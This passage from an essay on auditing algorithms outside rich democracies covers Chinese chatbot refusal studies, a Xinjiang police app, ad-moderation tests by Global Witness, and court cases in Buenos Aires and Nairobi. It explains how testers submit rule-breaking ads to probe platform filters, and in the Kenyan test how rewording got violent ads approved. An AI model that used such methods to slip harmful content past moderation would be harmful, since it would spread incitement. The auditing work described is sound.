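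Pan and Xu found that BaiChuan most often refused questions about democracy movements, followed by questions about Uyghurs and Tibetans. It seldom refused to discuss Chinese leaders, although Xi and his family are among the most heavily censored subjects on search engines. These findings are compatible because a chatbot can answer a neutral question about Xi with the official biography, much as a search engine can limit a search for his name to approved sites.

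Pan and Xu made two comparisons to test explanations other than government rules. The first tested whether Chinese companies may be training their models on more text from China's censored internet, which could leave unintended gaps. If that were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

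This comparison doesn't rule out a large role for training data. Waight and colleagues found that training text in one language can influence answers in another, so a model could refuse in English partly because of its Chinese training text. Pan and Xu also didn't test Ernie Bot in English.

The second comparison tested whether Chinese models were worse at answering questions in general, as they might be if Chinese companies had less money or computing power, or customers with different tastes. Pan and Xu picked 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as the 1911 revolution and the domestic violence law, and checked that Baidu returned information about them. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often than the more sensitive ones, and the gap with the American models was smaller.

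This is the more convincing of the two comparisons, and it probably understates the difference, because Pan and Xu compared the 30 questions with the full set of 145, which includes them. But censors have also removed material on sensitive subjects from the Chinese internet, so a model may have less information about them. Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases included "I do not know", so their method could count a genuine lack of information as censorship.

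Another clue is that the version of ChatGLM they tested, which came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. But this is only one model, and its origin in an academic project might also explain the difference.

Pan and Xu don't claim that the rules caused the refusals. The rules applied to every Chinese company at once, leaving no similar exempt companies for comparison, and the study didn't test the same models before and after the change. Pan and Xu describe government regulation as a possible important factor and accept that training data and engineering choices may also contribute. Their evidence supports a somewhat stronger reading, because the law requires companies to restrict this content and the refusals are concentrated on the subjects it covers. But the evidence isn't enough to determine how much of BaiChuan's 60% refusal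 rate comes from the law.

The test may also miss some of what users experience, because Pan and Xu sent most of their questions through a programming interface, while the public uses an app. When they tested Ernie Bot by hand, it ended the conversation after certain questions and erased it from the history.

The newest Chinese model they tested dates from early 2025, so the percentages may be out of date. The Oversight Board's later test included DeepSeek models, but it asked for criticism rather than facts. Respublica describes a more recent comparison by Ghent University researchers, who tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in the six official languages of the United Nations in 2025 and 2026. According to Respublica, the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat censored politics even more than the Chinese ones. If so, studies that treat political censorship in chatbots as mainly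 a Chinese problem cover too few countries.

### The Xinjiang police app

Anyone can send questions to a search engine or chatbot, but not to police software. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of an app that officials in Xinjiang, in north-western China, use to connect to a surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The system combines information about residents and flags people for investigation, some of whom end up in detention.

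Without the developer's consent, Human Rights Watch hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer a police surveillance app used in Xinjiang. The resulting report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), describes what they learned from the app's code and from the screens they could recreate. A person who knew the app recognised the screenshots.

The app prompts officials to record details as minor as the colour of a person's car. It flags 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many VPNs. Using too much electricity, using a phone registered to someone else, or having a relative with a new phone number can trigger an investigation. The app's list of suspicious behaviour also includes "often avoiding using the front door" and some religious activities, such as donating to mosques. Most of the listed behaviour has nothing to do with religion or ethnicity.

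Despite that last finding, the system may still treat ethnic groups unequally. Police might apply neutral rules mainly to Uyghurs, or the central system might give some facts more weight when the person is Uyghur. Human Rights Watch couldn't check, because it had no username or password for the app and didn't connect to the system's servers. It had the form officials fill in and the tasks the app can give them, but not the data or the software that decides whom to flag.

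An audit of the whole system would need to establish how many people it flags, how often it mistakes one person for another, and what happens to the people it flags. Human Rights Watch had interviewed former residents for an earlier report, and their accounts of officials' questions matched what the app asks for. Those interviews support the claim that police used the app in this way, but error rates can't be calculated from them. The version of the app that Human Rights Watch examined dates from November 2017, and the police may have changed the system since.

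### Beyond censorship

Apart from the audit of the Xinjiang app, all these audits concern political information that someone is trying to find or publish. They show fairly consistently that the companies running large platforms carry out much of the censorship themselves, and often leave users with something to read, such as approved news, a hostile blog or a polite refusal. A user who sees ten results on Yandex may not realise that anything is missing.

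These audits contain almost nothing about how algorithms affect people's work, credit or welfare. Citizen Lab's study included Jingdong, one of China's large online shops, but tested it only for banned words. Jingdong presumably also ranks sellers and products, and those rankings could affect many more people's incomes than a ban on searching for the Dalai Lama.

Part of the reason is that censorship is easier to audit. An auditor abroad can check in seconds whether a word is censored, and repeat the test thousands of times. To find out whether a delivery app underpays some couriers, the auditor would need pay records from real couriers, who would be easy to identify and might lose their jobs. Auditing credit and welfare systems requires a real person's identity and history. Foreign researchers may also think of censorship first when they think of China or Russia.

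The audits also cover a narrow range of countries. Several described earlier include the Gulf states or their leaders, but mostly as one item in an international comparison. *SWARM* used searches from Qatar to study Russian propaganda, not what search engines hide from Qataris. A study of how a Gulf government's own software treats migrant workers would need both a copy of the software, which Human Rights Watch had in Xinjiang, and the records that it lacked there.

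## Whether audits can change anything where civil society is weak

Human Rights Watch found what the Xinjiang police app prompts officials to record, but no Chinese newspaper, court or regulator was free to use that finding against the police. Pessimists expect most audits under such governments to end the same way. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that an audit leads to accountability through publication, not regulation, and a government that controls the press can prevent publication at home. It can also pressure companies, as Russia did when it got Google to block the Smart Voting lists.

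Optimists reply that the pressure can come from elsewhere. A global company has customers, shareholders and critical journalists in countries with a free press. A foreign funder can attach conditions to its money, and a government may have its own reasons to act. Users can sometimes act on their own, as the Kyrgyz parents could by sharing a device with their children. Both sides accept that an audit changes nothing unless someone with the power to act on its findings does so, but they disagree about whether that person has to be in the country concerned.

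### Naming companies

The classic evidence that publicity can prompt a company to act comes from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The audit named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and found that all three companies' software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test to see what had changed.

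All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit hadn't named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and that of a smaller company, Kairos, misclassified 22.5%.

The comparison suggests that being named made a difference, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in the first round, so they may have improved too. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors would use. Despite the improvement, commercial services still did worse on Indian faces in 2021 and 2022.

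Megvii's response is the most relevant to countries with a weak civil society, because the Beijing company corrected a fault that researchers in the United States had publicised, with no known pressure from Chinese campaigners. But Megvii was competing with IBM and Microsoft, and greater accuracy suited its customers, including any police forces among them. The case is weak evidence of what a company does when a correction would cost it money or anger its government.

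### Test ads for hatred and election lies

Global Witness, a campaign group in London, has repeatedly tested whether platforms enforce their own rules. It submits advertisements that plainly break those rules, waits for the platform to approve or reject them, and withdraws them before anyone can see them. The method needs no inside access and can be used from abroad. Meta says it holds ads to a stricter standard than ordinary posts, so when it approves an ad, this suggests it would also allow the same words in a post.

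Global Witness' *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023) describes the first tests, in which Facebook approved all eight test ads in Burmese that used real examples of incitement against the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority in Myanmar. Facebook also approved all 12 test ads in Amharic that called for violence during Ethiopia's civil war.

Before Kenya's 2022 election, Global Witness and Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, submitted ads to Facebook that called for ethnic violence, ten in Swahili and ten in English. Facebook approved the Swahili ads at once. It rejected the English ads for bad grammar and swearing, then approved them all after the testers fixed the grammar and removed the swearing but left in the calls to violence.

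Several of these tests had later rounds. The table gives the number of ads Facebook approved. Amnesty International ran the 2026 test in Brazil, and Global Witness and its partners ran the others.

| Country and content | First test | Later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, hate speech | 12 of 12 | 2 of 2 |
| Kenya, hate speech | 20 of 20 | 2 of 2 |
| Brazil, election lies | 10 of 10 (August 2022) | 4 of 10 and 5 of 10 (September 2022), 5 of 10 (October 2022), 8 of 14 (2026) |
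| United States, election lies | 5 of 20 (2022) | 7 of 20 (two days later), 1 of 8 (2024) |

Facebook's ad review showed no improvement when it was retested in Ethiopia and Kenya. After the first Ethiopian test, a Meta spokesperson admitted that the ads "shouldn't have been approved in the first place", and Facebook then approved two more. In Kenya, the second test came after Meta published a statement about its preparations for the election. Both retests were tiny and came soon after the first tests, so they can't rule out a slower improvement.

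Facebook's ad review in Brazil did improve. Global Witness and NetLab's *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on repeated failures by Meta* (2023) reports that after a leading newspaper, *O Globo*, covered the first result, Facebook approved only four of the original ten ads when Global Witness resubmitted them. Its approval of only five of ten new ads is better evidence, because it might simply have recognised the original ones. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a first round that much worse than the second only about once in 60 times.

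The filter was still erratic. Global Witness resubmitted the new ads in October, and Facebook again approved five, but not the same five. In January 2023, after rioters stormed government buildings in Brasília, Facebook approved 14 of 16 ads that called for the violent overthrow of the government or threatened supporters of the new president.

Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) reports a similar test before that year's presidential election. Facebook approved eight of 14 false ads, about the same share as in late 2022. It held the other six until the account holder proved their identity, which Meta requires for political ads. It also held a neutral political ad that contained nothing false, so the six may have been held only because they were political, and a verified account might have got all 14 approved.

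Meta usually replies that these samples are too small to represent how it enforces its rules. That is a fair objection to any estimate of how much hatred Facebook lets through, but it is weaker against the finding that Facebook approved 40 out of 40 violent ads in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kenya. Global Witness says it can't run much larger tests because they would require many accounts, which Meta forbids.

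Meta and Google also say that they review ads again after the first check, sometimes once the ads are live. Testers can't examine reviews of live ads without publishing hateful ads themselves. NetLab, a Brazilian laboratory, looked instead at ads that other people had already published. In the five weeks to 31 July 2022, it found 160 ads about the voting system, of which 27 attacked it. Meta then announced a ban on such attacks. In the second half of August, the share of ads about the voting system that attacked it fell from 17% to 10%, but there were 14 of them, slightly more per day than before the ban.

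### Whether poorer countries get weaker enforcement

Global Witness concludes that Meta makes more effort in the United States than elsewhere. The evidence for this is good but weaker than it looks, because most of the African and Asian tests used calls to violence, while the first American test used election lies, and Facebook seems to be worse at catching violence. In 2022 it approved 15 of 20 death threats against American election workers, a far higher share than for the election lies. It also approved all 12 extremist or otherwise harmful ads in a test in Norway, a rich country with a very free press.

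The fairest comparisons use similar ads in different countries. In 2022 Facebook approved all ten ads containing election disinformation in the first Brazilian test, but only a quarter of those in the first American one. According to Access Now and Global Witness' *Votes will not be counted* (2024), YouTube approved every such ad in Brazil but rejected every one in the United States, where it also banned the testers' channel.

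Access Now, a digital rights group, and Global Witness then tested YouTube's ad review in India before the 2024 election. They wrote 16 false messages, such as a claim that women could vote by text message, and made each into a short video ad in English, Hindi and Telugu. YouTube approved all 48. Language can't be the main explanation, since YouTube approved the English versions too. Google replied that the ads had passed only an initial check and that the testers had deleted them before its remaining reviews.

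Other groups found similar failures. Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (2024) reports that during the same election Meta approved 14 of 22 ads within a day, including calls to kill Muslims. Global Witness' *Facebook, X/Twitter, YouTube and TikTok approve violent misogynistic hate speech adverts* describes a South African test in English, Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu, in which all four platforms accepted ads that incited violence against women journalists.

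Results in rich countries have since looked better. Ortutay (2024), in *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation*, reports that Facebook approved one of eight false ads before the 2024 American election and TikTok approved four, although the testers had disguised the wording with numbers and symbols. Global Witness said Facebook had done much better than in 2022, but eight ads are too few to establish that. If Facebook had still been approving 30% of such ads, it would have approved one or none of the eight in about one test in four.

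Global Witness' *TikTok and YouTube pass new test* (2024) reports that both platforms stopped every ad in a British test, and argues that repeated tests and campaigning can make platforms improve. The best support for that argument is Brazil in 2022. But Brazil had a newspaper that publicised the finding and an electoral court that could fine platforms and order them to remove false claims. Britain has the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to manage the risk of foreign interference.

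Myanmar had neither. Meta didn't reply to Global Witness about its test there, but it told the Associated Press, an American news agency, that it had built a team of Burmese speakers. So Meta answered foreign pressure, but Global Witness lists no second test in Burmese that could show whether the pressure led to anything more than an answer.

### What a Kenyan state commission added

Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a state body set up after the deadly violence that followed the 2007 election, acted on the ad test the day after its publication. A commissioner told reporters that Facebook was "in violation of the laws of our country", as Gizmodo reported. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* notes that the commission's own inquiries had supported the same conclusion. The commission gave Meta a week to comply or face suspension, but ministers soon ruled out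 a shutdown.

Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, later wrote in a letter that pressure from the test had helped the company improve its software for finding such content. Foxglove's *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022) treats the letter as a sign of success. The title claims too much, because nobody outside Meta had measured hate speech on Facebook before and after, and Foxglove concedes in the same article that it doesn't know how much there was. The letter is still decent evidence that an audit from abroad, backed by a local authority, got a company to act.

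### The Buenos Aires facial recognition case

A court can order the owner of a closed system to open it, which no outside tester can do. In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires connected facial recognition software to some of its street cameras. The software compared passers-by with a national list of fugitives and alerted the police when it found a match (Future of Privacy Forum, *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*). The main safeguard was that the city needed a court order to load anyone who wasn't on that list (Ministerio Público Fiscal, the Argentine public prosecution service, 2023).

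Two Argentine groups, the digital rights observatory ODIA and the human rights organisation CELS, challenged the system in court. CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023) reports that the city police had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people, including politicians, journalists and human rights activists.

The court also had experts examine the system itself. Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina’s justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* reports that they found records of 15,459 people who were not on the fugitive list, and that someone had deleted hundreds of other records. The experts came from the city police, whose conduct was in question, and from the airport police, who answer to the national government. The finding went against the city even though these experts don't seem very independent.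 To make it, they needed the system's records and the list of people it was allowed to hold, but not an estimate of how well the software recognised faces.

The court challenge nearly failed in July 2022, after the expert report was complete. The city's highest court granted the city government's request to remove Roberto Gallardo, the judge who had suspended the system. La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reports that it also upheld the city's appeal against the suspension. A second judge nevertheless ruled in September that the city's use of the system was unconstitutional, and an appeals court upheld that ruling in April 2023.

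The result has lasted in Buenos Aires but hasn't spread. In *Reconocimiento facial*, Brodersen (2025) described the city's system as still suspended at the end of that year, while similar systems were advancing in several Argentine provinces. Stopping each of those systems might require a separate lawsuit.

This is the strongest case of an audit stopping a government system outside the West. It is weak evidence about authoritarian states, because it depended on Argentina having campaigners who could sue the police, a judge willing to demand the records, and a second judge who ruled against the city after the first was taken off the case.

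### The Kenyan case against Meta

A lawsuit in Nairobi tests whether people can sue in another country when their own courts offer little hope. In November 2021 gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Ethiopia, after Facebook posts named him and falsely accused him. His son, Abrham Meareg, had reported the posts to Facebook. In December 2022 he sued Meta in Kenya. His co-plaintiffs are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian human rights researcher, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group. The plaintiffs want a compensation fund of more than $1 billion, more moderators, and changes to how Facebook promotes inflammatory posts.

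The claimants sued in Kenya because moderators in Nairobi had handled Facebook content from much of the region. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it isn't registered there. In April 2025, more than two years after the claimants sued, the High Court ruled that it could hear the case. The ruling did not decide whether Meta was to blame.

Foxglove, which had worked on the Amharic ad test, supports the claimants. The test is relevant to one part of their argument because it showed that Facebook failed to catch open calls for violence in Amharic a few months after the killing. It can't show that Facebook's ranking software spread the posts about Meareg Amare, or that the posts led to his death. The claimants would need Meta's internal records to show either. If the court orders Meta to hand them over, the case could reveal more than any outside audit has, but it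 hasn't yet.

### Chinese inspections

China audits algorithms more systematically than most democracies do. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company has ten working days from launch to report what type of algorithm it uses and where, along with its own assessment of the risks. The public can read only a short description of each filing.

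The rules for chatbots are stricter. Besides passing a security assessment, a company has to file its algorithm before launch instead of after it, and Pan and Xu report that 238 generative AI services completed the process in 2024. Under a technical standard published that February, a company should test its chatbot on at least 500 questions it ought to refuse and at least 500 it ought to answer, including some about China's political system and history. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

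This is nearly the same method Pan and Xu used, except that the Chinese standard counts as a pass what they counted as a sign of censorship. The second list is meant to stop companies from refusing every political-sounding question as a precaution, so a chatbot has to give an acceptable answer about the Communist Party.

The regulator also does its own checks. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute cited by Pan and Xu, specialised teams inspect chatbots, focusing on whether they respond "appropriately" to politically sensitive questions. In a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable sources of training data and that other companies had improved their filters for political and pornographic material. BaiChuan's 2023 model had already refused more of Pan and Xu's questions than any other model they tested.

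The regulator's own announcement is the only evidence for these changes, and no outsider has compared the same chatbots before and after. But companies have strong reason to comply, because the regulator can fine them or shut them down. Audits can change how a system behaves without help from civil society, but the body with the power to punish also decides what counts as a fault.

### Chinese couriers and ride-hailing prices

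The same government has also acted on harms that ordinary people complain about. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", an investigation based on interviews with couriers. It reported that the software of the two big food-delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, kept cutting the time allowed for each order, so riders ran red lights to avoid penalties. The article spread widely. Within days Ele.me said it would let customers offer to wait a few minutes longer, and Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway.

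In July 2021 seven Chinese government bodies told delivery platforms not to set riders' targets with the "strictest algorithm", and to make sure riders earned at least the local minimum wage. The algorithm rules of March 2022 added a duty to protect workers whose orders, pay and hours are set by software.

The article probably helped. The official guidance addressed its central complaint, which had received much less attention before. But Beijing was turning against its large technology companies at the time for other reasons, and it opened an antitrust investigation into Meituan in April 2021. The article was also journalism rather than an audit, because the reporters didn't test the software.

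Research on ride-hailing prices comes closer to an audit, but there is less reason to think it changed anything. A team led by Sun Jinyun of Fudan University took more than 800 rides in five cities and reported in early 2021 that iPhone users were more likely than others to be sent a more expensive class of car. China later banned platforms from using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. But regulators had already published draft antitrust guidelines against the practice in November 2020, so the study can't have started the policy, though it may have added to public anger.

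It is hard to say whether couriers or passengers are better off, because outsiders can't inspect the dispatch software. In November 2024 the authorities began another campaign that targeted, among other things, pressure on delivery workers and unfair pricing, which suggests that the earlier rules had solved neither problem. The government also didn't want couriers to demand changes themselves. In February 2021 police detained Chen Guojiang, who ran a large network of chat groups for riders and had criticised the platforms' bonuses.

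Chinese researchers and reporters can sometimes influence how algorithms treat people, at least when the target is a private company that the government already wants to restrain. Foreign researchers have largely ignored this opportunity to audit wages, prices and product rankings, though it does not extend to auditing the police.

### How much can come from outside

Of these routes, publicity aimed at a company with international customers has the best evidence of working without local campaigners, though that evidence comes mostly from the Megvii case. Ad tests can embarrass a platform anywhere, but the only measured improvement outside the rich democracies came in Brazil, where local institutions added to the pressure. The Buenos Aires case depended entirely on local institutions. Foreign lawsuits might one day replace such institutions, but the Nairobi case has not yet shown that they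 can.

There is very little evidence on the hardest case, a government's own system in an authoritarian state. The present evidence supports the pessimists, but few audits of such systems have been completed, so there have been few chances to see one succeed. The pessimists are too gloomy about platforms, since even in Myanmar Meta felt it had to answer somebody.

### Harms an audit can do

Censors can learn from an audit of censorship what is still getting through. Pan and Xu reported that ChatGLM seldom refused their questions, and anyone at the Chinese regulator could read that finding. It probably added little danger, because the regulator has its own inspectors and lists of questions. The danger is greater when an audit finds a loophole that people are using and the authorities haven't noticed, such as a phrase that gets a banned page past a filter. Auditors can publish the overall rate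 and withhold the working examples. Global Witness already does something similar with its ads, giving the full texts to Meta's Oversight Board but not to the public.

Local partners may be harmed because of a finding that brings credit to a foreign university. Ad tests carry less of this risk than most methods because they can be run from abroad without volunteers' accounts, as Amnesty did when it submitted its Brazilian ads from London. But they still need someone who knows which slurs and rumours are circulating. Dagim Afewerk Mekonnen, the Ethiopian researcher on the Amharic test, was named as a partner while his country was at war. He may well have wanted the credit, but a partner should be able to make that choice once the results are known, when the danger is easier to judge.

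Findings about hate speech can also give a government an excuse to silence a platform. The Kenyan commission threatened to suspend Facebook less than two weeks before an election, when a shutdown would have cut off ordinary political argument along with the incitement. Ministers decided against it, but a more repressive government might use the same report to justify a shutdown.

A favourable result can do harm too, if people trust it more than they should. The British test used only four ads on each platform, and a filter that caught half of such ads would still stop all four about once in 16 tries. Certificates can also mislead, because they may not cover what the software does. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's procedures and paperwork, not how any particular system behaves. A welfare ministry could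 hold the certificate while its software cut off the wrong families, and where no newspaper or court can investigate the software, the public may never see anything but the certificate.
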